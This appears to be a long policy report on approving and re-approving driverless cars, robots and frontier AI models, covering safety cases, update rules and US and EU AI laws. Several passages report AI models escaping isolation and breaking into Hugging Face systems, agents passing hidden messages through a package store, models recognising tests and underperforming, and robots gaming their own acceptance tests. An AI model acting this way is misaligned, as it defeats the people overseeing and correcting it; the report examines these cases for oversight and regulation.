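NHTSA's 517 crash reports can't answer this, because a rate also requires the number of miles driven. A Waymo study published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* supplies both for one company. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) looked at 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the NHTSA order, and estimated human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. They then adjusted the human rates to match where Waymo drives, and to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The comparison is:

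reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or death was 85% lower than the human rate. Its rate of crashes with any injury was 92% lower for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% lower for those involving cyclists and 96% lower for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

These are large differences. The researchers worked for the company, but the crash reports behind the figures are public, so others can check the results. The serious-injury figure is less certain than it looks because such crashes are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. The study covered too few miles to show much about deaths. At a typical American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one death over the same distance. By the rule used earlier for robots, showing a lower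 death rate would take about 250 million miles without a death.

The figures for human drivers also include people who were drunk, tired or reckless. Beating that average is good for public safety, but it is easier than matching the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. The results also apply only to Waymo's system on the roads where it operated, and can't be assumed to hold for other driverless taxis, such as Cruise's.

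### Can a maker argue its way to approval?

The maker writes the safety case, so it chooses which claims to make and which evidence to show. Critics can reasonably worry that it will focus on the hazards it has solved. The taxi company might write hundreds of pages about pedestrians behind vans and never mention a person under the car, and an auditor who checked only those pages would find nothing wrong.

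Supporters reply that the maker doesn't have a free choice, that auditors look for gaps, and that data from the road reveal what the auditors missed. The UN rules set requirements that every case must meet. Under the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, coverage is judged by operating conditions, driving skills, types of situation and traffic rules together, because none is enough alone. Assessors can also choose situations for their own tests.

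But the audits have weak points. Another British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and some instructions have no matching requirement. The European Commission revised the draft guidance on testing how a car responds when it can no longer drive normally, removing references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes and encouraging makers to explain their choices. The guidance also doesn't require test laboratories to be formally accredited. Japan has warned that systems using one AI model for the entire driving task give limited insight into their decisions and make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An auditor of such a system may have to accept the maker's explanation.

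Road data correct some of these errors. NHTSA's recalls show that reports can lead to repairs. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director calls operational experience the true test of these systems and wants the rules to change as evidence accumulates. Learning from crashes is slow and people get hurt, so regulators are also looking at near misses. GlobalAutoRegs describes European Commission research on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These measures could flag risky behaviour before anyone is hurt. However, the records came from human drivers, and neither measure would have detected a woman under a taxi.

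The reply is therefore convincing for faults common enough to show up in data, but much less so for rare, severe ones. For those, regulators need assessors who list the ways the vehicle could fail before reading the maker's own list. Regulators also need direct access to recordings and the power to suspend operations while they investigate.

### Lessons for robots and AI models

Staged approval carries over well to robots. A regulator could approve a warehouse robot for one enclosed area, then widen the permission after reviewing the robot's record there. The same approach could work for an AI model that a company runs on its own servers, with limits at first on the tools it may use and the tasks it may do. It would not work for a model that people have already downloaded.

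Safety cases also apply beyond cars, and some AI developers already write them. Robot makers can reuse much of what goes into a car's safety case, such as stopping distances and sensor tests. A safety case for a general-purpose model is harder to write, because its maker can't list the conditions in which people will use it the way a carmaker can list streets, speeds and weather.

UN experts are considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs reports that separate approval could avoid repeated assessments, but that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and it could be unclear who was legally responsible. A robot maker that buys its AI model from another company has the same problems. Britain makes a named company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. Doing the same for robots would be useful, provided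 that company can get the information it needs from its suppliers.

The comparison with human drivers is harder to copy for robots and AI models. Driving has written rules, millions of licensed drivers, and police records that researchers can combine with estimates of miles driven. American records of robot injuries don't include a reliable count of the workers exposed. An AI model that handles a company's payments has no obvious equivalent of a mile driven. Its mistakes may also go unnoticed for months, whereas a collision usually leaves a damaged car and a witness.

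Cars also have a fairly good response to trouble: they can slow down and stop. Even that can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in fast traffic, and Cruise's taxi did its worst damage after it had stopped once. A balancing robot may fall when it stops, and an AI model that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. The maker of either product would have to show what a safe stop is before relying on one in a safety case.

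## When does an update need a new approval?

A safety case or certificate describes one version of a robot's software, so after each update someone has to decide whether the old approval still applies.

If regulators re-approve every update, safety fixes arrive late. Suppose a fault in a fleet of 1,000 robots injures someone once every 100,000 hours of operation, and each robot runs for 500 hours a month. Waiting three months for approval of the fix would lead to about 15 more injuries. But if nobody re-examines updates, the robot can gradually become a different product. Twenty updates that each raise the rate of dangerous failures by 5% would together multiply it by about 2.7, although no single update would look alarming.

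Regulators have tried four ways of deciding which updates need fresh scrutiny, and one example shows how they differ. A company that makes wheeled warehouse robots sends its customers a new learned controller that raises the robots' top speed from 1.2 to 1.6 metres per second. A laser scanner and a short conventional program still stop the robot when someone is within 0.95 m. The new controller may be safer than the old one, but nobody has shown that it is. The old controller ran for 30,000 test hours without a dangerous failure, and the new one for only 3,000. By the 3/n rule, these tests support a rate below one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours for the old controller, but only below one per 1,000 hours for the new one.

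The extra speed also makes the guard less effective. This robot has the same reaction time and brakes as the one in the earlier guard example. It used to stop in 0.75 m but now needs 1.2 m, so it would hit a person standing 0.95 m away at about 0.9 metres per second.

### Substantial modification

Under the EU's old Machinery Directive, a "substantial modification" could require a new CE mark, but the directive gave little guidance on what counted as substantial. Makers, integrators and national bodies had to judge for themselves, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

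The Machinery Regulation is more specific. In the text that the European Union consolidated in May 2026, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use is substantial only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

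A company that makes such a change legally becomes the machine's manufacturer, even if another company built it. It must reassess the machine and take responsibility for its compliance. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

The faster controller clearly increases a risk, so whether the update is a substantial modification depends on the other two conditions. The recitals of the EU Regulation, which explain its purpose, call for the original risk assessment to cover any software updates the maker foresees. A maker that planned and assessed a speed of 1.6 metres per second from the start could release the update without making a substantial modification.

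If the maker had never considered higher speeds, whether the update was a substantial change would depend on how the maker adapted the guard. Adding a second scanner and connecting it to the safety controls would make the change substantial. Extending the existing scanner's stopping zone to 1.4 m is less clear, because it changes a safety setting without adding a device. The maker could argue that this is not substantial, even though a mistake in that setting could injure someone.

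The definition is based on whether the update increases a risk and does not mention the number of test hours. With so little testing, the maker may not know whether the risk has increased, and it could honestly report that it had found no new hazard in the controller.

Other parts of the Regulation are stricter. Robots that leave the factory with the new controller must meet the safety requirements as new products. If a notified body has certified a design, the certificate lasts at most five years, and the maker must report any change that may affect compliance and obtain an addition to the certificate. The robot in the example would probably not need this step, because its scanner, not its learned controller, performs the safety function.

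The EU's AI Act defines substantial changes more broadly for high-risk AI systems. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's requirements include accuracy and robustness, so a lack of testing could affect whether a change is substantial. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that other companies can also take on the provider's obligations by making a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

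The warehouse robot would probably not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. A law in force since 27 July 2026 amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the law moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where the technical obligations for high-risk systems do not apply. Those obligations start in late 2027 or 2028 for the systems that remain covered. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

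### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the maker has developed them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. For AI-enabled devices, FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

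The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but a similar plan could work for them. It might allow speeds of up to 1.6 metres per second on dry, level floors, provided that each new controller completes 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure and the maker measures the stopping distance again. The new controller has completed only 3,000 hours, so it would not qualify yet, but a hundred robots running continuously could complete the other 27,000 in about 11 days.

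Of the four methods, only advance approval would automatically hold back the update because of the missing test hours. But it works only for changes that the maker can describe beforehand, so it would not help with an urgent fix for an unexpected fault. A vague plan to "improve navigation" could also cover almost anything, and if the regulator accepted too low a test requirement at the start, every later update under the plan could be released with too little testing.

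### Auditing the update process

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles. Authorities assess the carmaker's software update management system, its process for preparing, checking and releasing updates. They then issue a certificate that lasts up to three years.

For each update, the carmaker must work out whether the update affects anything the authorities approved, and record its decision. If it does, the carmaker must ask whether the existing approval needs an extension or the vehicle needs a new approval. Otherwise, the carmaker can release the update itself. If a wireless update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

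Under a similar rule for robots, the maker would have to report the higher speed if the original approval had specified 1.2 metres per second. If the new controller kept to the old speed but took corners closer to people, the maker might conclude that nothing covered by the approval had changed, and the authority might not review that decision until the next audit. The low number of test hours would matter only if the maker's own process required more.

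This method suits companies that update their products often. A company that releases an update every week will release about 150 during a three-year certificate, far more than an authority could examine in detail. But the company has to judge its own changes, often with a release date approaching. Random checks of recent updates would give it more reason to be careful. The Machinery Regulation offers a related option, in which a notified body approves and monitors a manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing.

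### Measuring the size of a change

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover companies that modify another developer's general-purpose AI model. As an indicative rule, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if:

computing operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 1 × 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later updates count as part of the same model's development.

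Suppose the robot maker created its new controller by modifying such a model with 10²² operations. That is a thousandth of the threshold, so the maker would not become the model's provider. The robot's speed and test hours would make no difference, because the rule is meant to determine who is responsible for the model, not whether a robot needs retesting.

Computing power is still an attractive measure because a company can estimate it before starting work, and the rule spares thousands of small companies that make minor adjustments. But changes that need little computing power can have large effects. In 2023, a research team led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

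Some changes require no training. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, find that recent robotics research increasingly changes robots after deployment through their prompts, stored memories, reward functions and small add-on modules. A new prompt letting a robot enter occupied rooms could matter more than weeks of retraining, yet it would add nothing to the training total.

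A proportional threshold also rises with the size of the original model. If a model took ten times as much computing power to train, a company could use ten times as much to modify it before needing a new approval, even though a larger model may be more dangerous. Two companies could also modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original computing power, and both stay below the threshold unless regulators added their contributions together.

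A regulator could keep the compute threshold and add a short list of changes that always need review, such as removing a guard, raising a speed limit or giving a model access to payments. The list would catch several dangerous changes that the threshold misses, though not all of them.

### Robots that update themselves

Most humanoid robots stop learning when they leave the laboratory, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but researchers are developing ways for them to learn from their own work. Such a robot might change its behaviour in a way that no engineer has reviewed. Existing safety standards provide no clear way to recertify a robot as its behaviour changes.

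Nguyen and colleagues propose that for such robots "the unit of approval is the update", rather than each action. They describe five layers of protection but don't turn the idea into a legal procedure. The first limits the size of each change, which makes mistakes easier to detect and reverse. The robot then tests the change in a simulator or a learned model of the world. Protected safety skills must not get worse, and the robot's goals must still match what its operator and users want. Finally, people can pause the learning, restore an earlier version and prevent changes to critical parts.

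The rule on protected skills would be especially useful to a regulator, because an update can improve average performance while damaging a rarely used safety skill. Suppose a balancing robot kneels once in every 1,000 tasks. An update raises its success at ordinary tasks from 98% to 99%, but lowers its success at kneeling from 99.9% to 90%. The overall success rate rises by almost one percentage point, although kneeling now fails a hundred times as often.

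Testing the skill separately would reveal the problem quickly. If one kneel in ten fails, a test of 30 kneels has about a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 successful kneels, or 50 hours at one a minute, which a maker could do for every monthly update. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces such a rule.

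Simulated checks become less reliable as a robot's joints wear out or someone replaces its gripper, because the simulator's model of the robot becomes less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small changes after a gripper replacement until the robot has gathered enough experience with the new one.

The definition of substantial modification fits these robots poorly. A manufacturer that sells a robot designed to keep learning has arguably planned for the changes, so they might never count as substantial. The Machinery Regulation does require the manufacturer to assess foreseeable changes in behaviour before sale, and to prevent the robot from altering its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. These duties are sensible, but the manufacturer has to fulfil them before it knows what the robot will learn.

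*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) considers robots that would also improve their own method of learning. It found no demonstration of this in the research it surveyed, under a definition that requires each new method to produce better improvements than the last. Such a robot could change the test it uses to accept updates, then learn to pass that test without getting better. The paper therefore calls for an independent evaluator, using tasks that the robot's learning process can't read, train on or modify. When adding new tasks, the evaluator would have to either retest earlier versions or keep a fixed set of tasks for comparison.

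### What an upgrade test measured

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested how robot control systems respond when part of their software changes during a task. In 25 simulated household scenarios, the researchers introduced a new version, changed what the robot was allowed to do or marked a function as obsolete. The system had to detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and continue or refuse.

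| System | Upgrades detected | Permission violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with version and permission checks | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Planner that picks actions it is likely to manage | 68% | 28% | 100% |
| Planner that writes its own code | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Planner that only tries to finish the task | 40% | 50% | 100% |

A customer who looked only at completed tasks would choose any of the other planners over the one with checks. That planner may have failed some tasks because of the benchmark's design, since in about a fifth of the scenarios no action could satisfy every rule. It scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans after an upgrade, though the others scored zero.

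The comparison shows that a planner can complete its task while violating permissions, but it is weaker evidence of how real products would perform. The planners that write code and pick likely actions were simplified imitations of published systems, and the researchers wrote the policies that defined the correct responses. A planner built with a version checker should be good at noticing new versions. Even with no violations in 25 independent scenarios, its true violation rate could be as high as 11%.

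The benchmark also did not measure physical harm. The warehouse robot could recognise its new controller, confirm that it had permission to move and still need 1.2 m to stop. A useful upgrade test would run the robot with the old and new controllers in the same situations, measure its stopping distance with each and repeat the tests of rare safety skills.

Urgent fixes may need a shorter test. If a maker discovered the stopping problem after release, a regulator could let the maker restore the 1.2 metres per second limit immediately and submit the full evidence later. The same permission would be riskier for a fix that made a balancing robot stop more often, because the robot could fall each time it stopped.

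## What must developers of highly autonomous AI models show today?

None of the main laws on highly autonomous AI models requires approval, so re-approving updates is hardly an issue. Developers mostly have to write down how they manage the dangers, publish at least part of that plan and report serious incidents.

A developer might promise to stop any training run in which a model accesses the internet without permission. If the law requires the developer to publish this promise, outsiders can compare it with other developers' promises. If an auditor also checks the developer's records, outsiders can learn whether it kept the promise. But neither step shows whether stopping such runs is enough to make the model safe. Under an approval system, an authority would have to decide that before the model's release, and it would need a test or standard to do so.

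### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this group have had to test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of older models have a later deadline.

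A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They must normally let outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The first report on a serious incident is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

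The public sees less of a developer's framework than the Commission does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's public summary of the framework it wrote under the Code. It also serves as the framework that California requires.

The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond making companies publish their plans, but the Commission has to notice a problem before it can use them.

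### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must all publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and must normally send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The law also protects whistleblowers.

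SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break the promises in its framework, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Under Coglianese and Lazer's model of company planning, a developer has little legal reason to keep a promise if keeping it costs more than the expected penalty. Pausing a large training run for two weeks could easily cost more than $1 million. Companies also choose what to promise, so they can make vague promises that are harder to break.

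New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this.

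Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal whether the developer in the example really stopped its training runs. None of the three states requires an official to approve a model before its release.

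### Where loss of control enters the law

All of these laws use computing power, revenue or both to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A developer therefore has the same duties whether customers use its model as a chatbot or let it work alone all night. Autonomy matters later, when developers assess the dangers.

The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

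California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident can involve a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It can also involve a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

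An incident in July 2026 shows how much these definitions leave out. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. Agents that were supposed to be separate left messages for each other in a service for storing software packages and used the same service to reach the internet.

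This was clearly a loss of control, but nobody died and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether hidden messages in a package store meet that description. EU duties depend mainly on a company placing a model on the market, so they could leave out a model kept inside the company.

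### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the state legislation with a single federal law. It would sort developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
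| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an independent verification organisation for ongoing assessment |

The bill measures these sums over the previous 36 months. A company that had spent $12 billion on development but earned $4 billion would not be in the top tier, however dangerous its model was.

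The bill's summary lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without mentioning injury, so developers would probably have to report something like the Hugging Face break-in. After that incident, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The yearly audit checks whether a company complies with its duties. A government-licensed independent verification organisation would continually assess whether the company's safeguards are good enough. It could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. This assessment comes closer to approval than the audit does, although the developer wouldn't need a favourable verdict before releasing a model.

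The standard for safeguards is weak. They are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model easily meets the standard, although most people would probably consider the risk far too high. Machinery law is stricter, since a manufacturer must reduce a hazard through design where it can, however useful the machine is.

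A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the second would govern the licensing and oversight of verification organisations. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties, a problem robot regulators also face with updates.

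### Who should be able to stop a model?

The federal proposals disagree most about emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect without notice if the danger were too close to allow it, and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

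In October 2026 the news outlet Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) strongly criticizes the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

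Senate negotiators have discussed a third approach. The government could block the release of certain models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

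| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, with court review afterwards |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Can certify themselves | Negotiators disagree about who should run tests |
| Power to write detailed rules | Yes, in limited areas | No power to set standards for evaluators or safe models | No published text |
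| State frontier-safety laws | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws |

The main argument for letting an official act first is speed. If a model is already helping someone build a weapon, a court may need days to understand evidence that the department's experts could assess in hours. Officials would also need less proof than a court to act on an early warning.

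The main argument for making the government go to court first is that it could otherwise use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted. If an order stopped all sales for 45 days, a company with $5 billion in annual sales would lose about $600 million. Even an order that a court later overturned could therefore do serious damage, and a company might do the government a favour just to avoid one.

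The FRONTIER Act limits the danger of abuse. Orders expire, they must include reasons and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress receives a copy. But 45 days is a long time for an order to rest on a preliminary judgement. A better compromise might let the Secretary stop a model for a few days, then require a judge's approval to keep it stopped. The judge should also weigh the harm that could follow if the model kept running.

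### Who should check the evaluators and write the rules?

Self-certification would let more organisations become evaluators, and the government couldn't use licences to favour its friends. But developers could shop around. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, Hashim reports. Licensing would reduce this problem but not remove it, since developers would still hire their own verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act. Congress's audit office would therefore have to report every year on how independent these organisations are.

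A law without rulemaking powers is more predictable, and officials can't change it to punish a company. It also goes out of date faster. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The FRONTIER Act allows this only in part. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but apparently couldn't lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law wouldn't cover those models until Congress acted.

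The sponsors want a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They also say the tiers would spare start-ups. Several dozen state laws with different reporting deadlines would waste effort that companies could spend on safety. But in a letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations ask Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. They also want the government to set binding safety standards and make independent audits compulsory. Illinois is the only state with an audit requirement, and a weak federal law could replace it before the first audit takes place.

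None of the proposals has got far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that members introduced the bill in the House on 23 July and that it went to two committees the same day, and it was still there in early September. Anthropic's text is a discussion draft, and the company has said it will revise the wording on state laws. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

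### What OpenAI did without a legal order

Well before these bills, many developers had promised to halt development under certain conditions, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. In 2026 OpenAI stopped expensive work without a regulator forcing it to.

The first pause involved a model that worked for long periods on open-ended tasks. OpenAI stopped using it internally after it behaved in ways the company's tests had missed, and restored limited access in July (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). The model's persistence made it useful for mathematics, but also gave it more chances to do things users had not authorised.

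The Hugging Face incident led to a larger pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert.

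On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. That seems much longer than the 30-minute rule from August allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

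An audit could reveal delays like this one when a company doesn't disclose them. OpenAI chose to disclose the timing, but a less open company could have published the same 30-minute rule without revealing how long it took to stop the work. A government could hardly investigate a breach and issue an emergency order in the time OpenAI took to respond, so its power to stop models would be more useful against dangers that last for days or weeks.

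After the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those the UN rules require for driverless cars. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of more capable models behaves in new ways.

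In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages with a safety review between them. In the first, researchers train and test a model in isolation because they can't yet rely on its good behaviour. In the second, staff use it for real work with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI regards this as a major step up in risk, and here it monitors all use of its frontier models. The third stage is release to customers, and the most capable models also go through outside testing before release.

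The stages resemble the widening permissions that American regulators can give driverless cars, except that OpenAI grants the permission to itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. No outsider can veto a release under this process. The pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically possible and that a leading company can tolerate the delay. They are much weaker evidence that other developers would stop, or that OpenAI would do so again if a rival were about to overtake it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself says it wants public institutions to be better able to evaluate models before release.

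### Could today's tests support a certificate?

Developers can run millions of trials of an AI model automatically, which is a big advantage over testing a robot. Suppose customers give a model a million tasks a day, and a regulator wants it to take an unauthorised action no more than once a day. By the 3/n rule, the model would have to complete 3 million test tasks without a violation, which might be expensive but wouldn't take years.

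The trouble is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. Only the other tests provide any evidence, so the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record becomes:

failure rate ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the model recognises 99.9% of tests, 3 million tests provide no more evidence than 3,000 that it doesn't recognise. That evidence would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 tasks, which could still mean 1,000 unauthorised actions a day. The regulator would also need to know r, which is hard to measure.

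OpenAI accounts for this problem in its levels for loss of control. A model at the lowest level can recognise some tests if prompted, and may deliberately do worse on them if told to. At the second level, it can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of test. At the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence when the model is more capable. OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory, so a regulator would struggle to turn them into a legal pass mark.

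Test conditions may also differ from real use. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞, and tests of one agent might reveal little about how such a group behaves. Customers can also give a model better tools after release, so OpenAI treats the ability it measures in a test as the least the model can do.

A regulator can learn more from a dangerous test result than from a reassuring one. If a model breaks into well-protected systems during a test, the regulator knows that it can do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how evaluations led the company to give its Astra model its highest rating for cyber capability, which triggered stronger safeguards. A law could reasonably do the same, automatically imposing stricter duties after a dangerous result. A reassuring result can't yet justify certifying a highly autonomous model as safe in general.

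Regulators could make more progress by testing the safeguards. An assessor could stage violations without telling the monitoring team, then measure how many the team detects and how long the team takes to stop the model. Another team could try to break out of the isolated environment. OpenAI already has its own models try this. The results would apply only to the model version, tools and computer systems tested, and a more capable model might still find a way out that the assessors missed. But the tests would let an outsider check a promise such as stopping a model in 35 seconds, which is more than current laws require.

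## Should the law favour AI designs with less autonomy?

Testing a developer's safeguards shows how well the developer can catch a model that misbehaves. A regulator could also limit how much a model does on its own, so that there is less misbehaviour to catch. Machine safety law ranks inherently safe design above adding a guard, and limiting autonomy is closer to inherently safe design.

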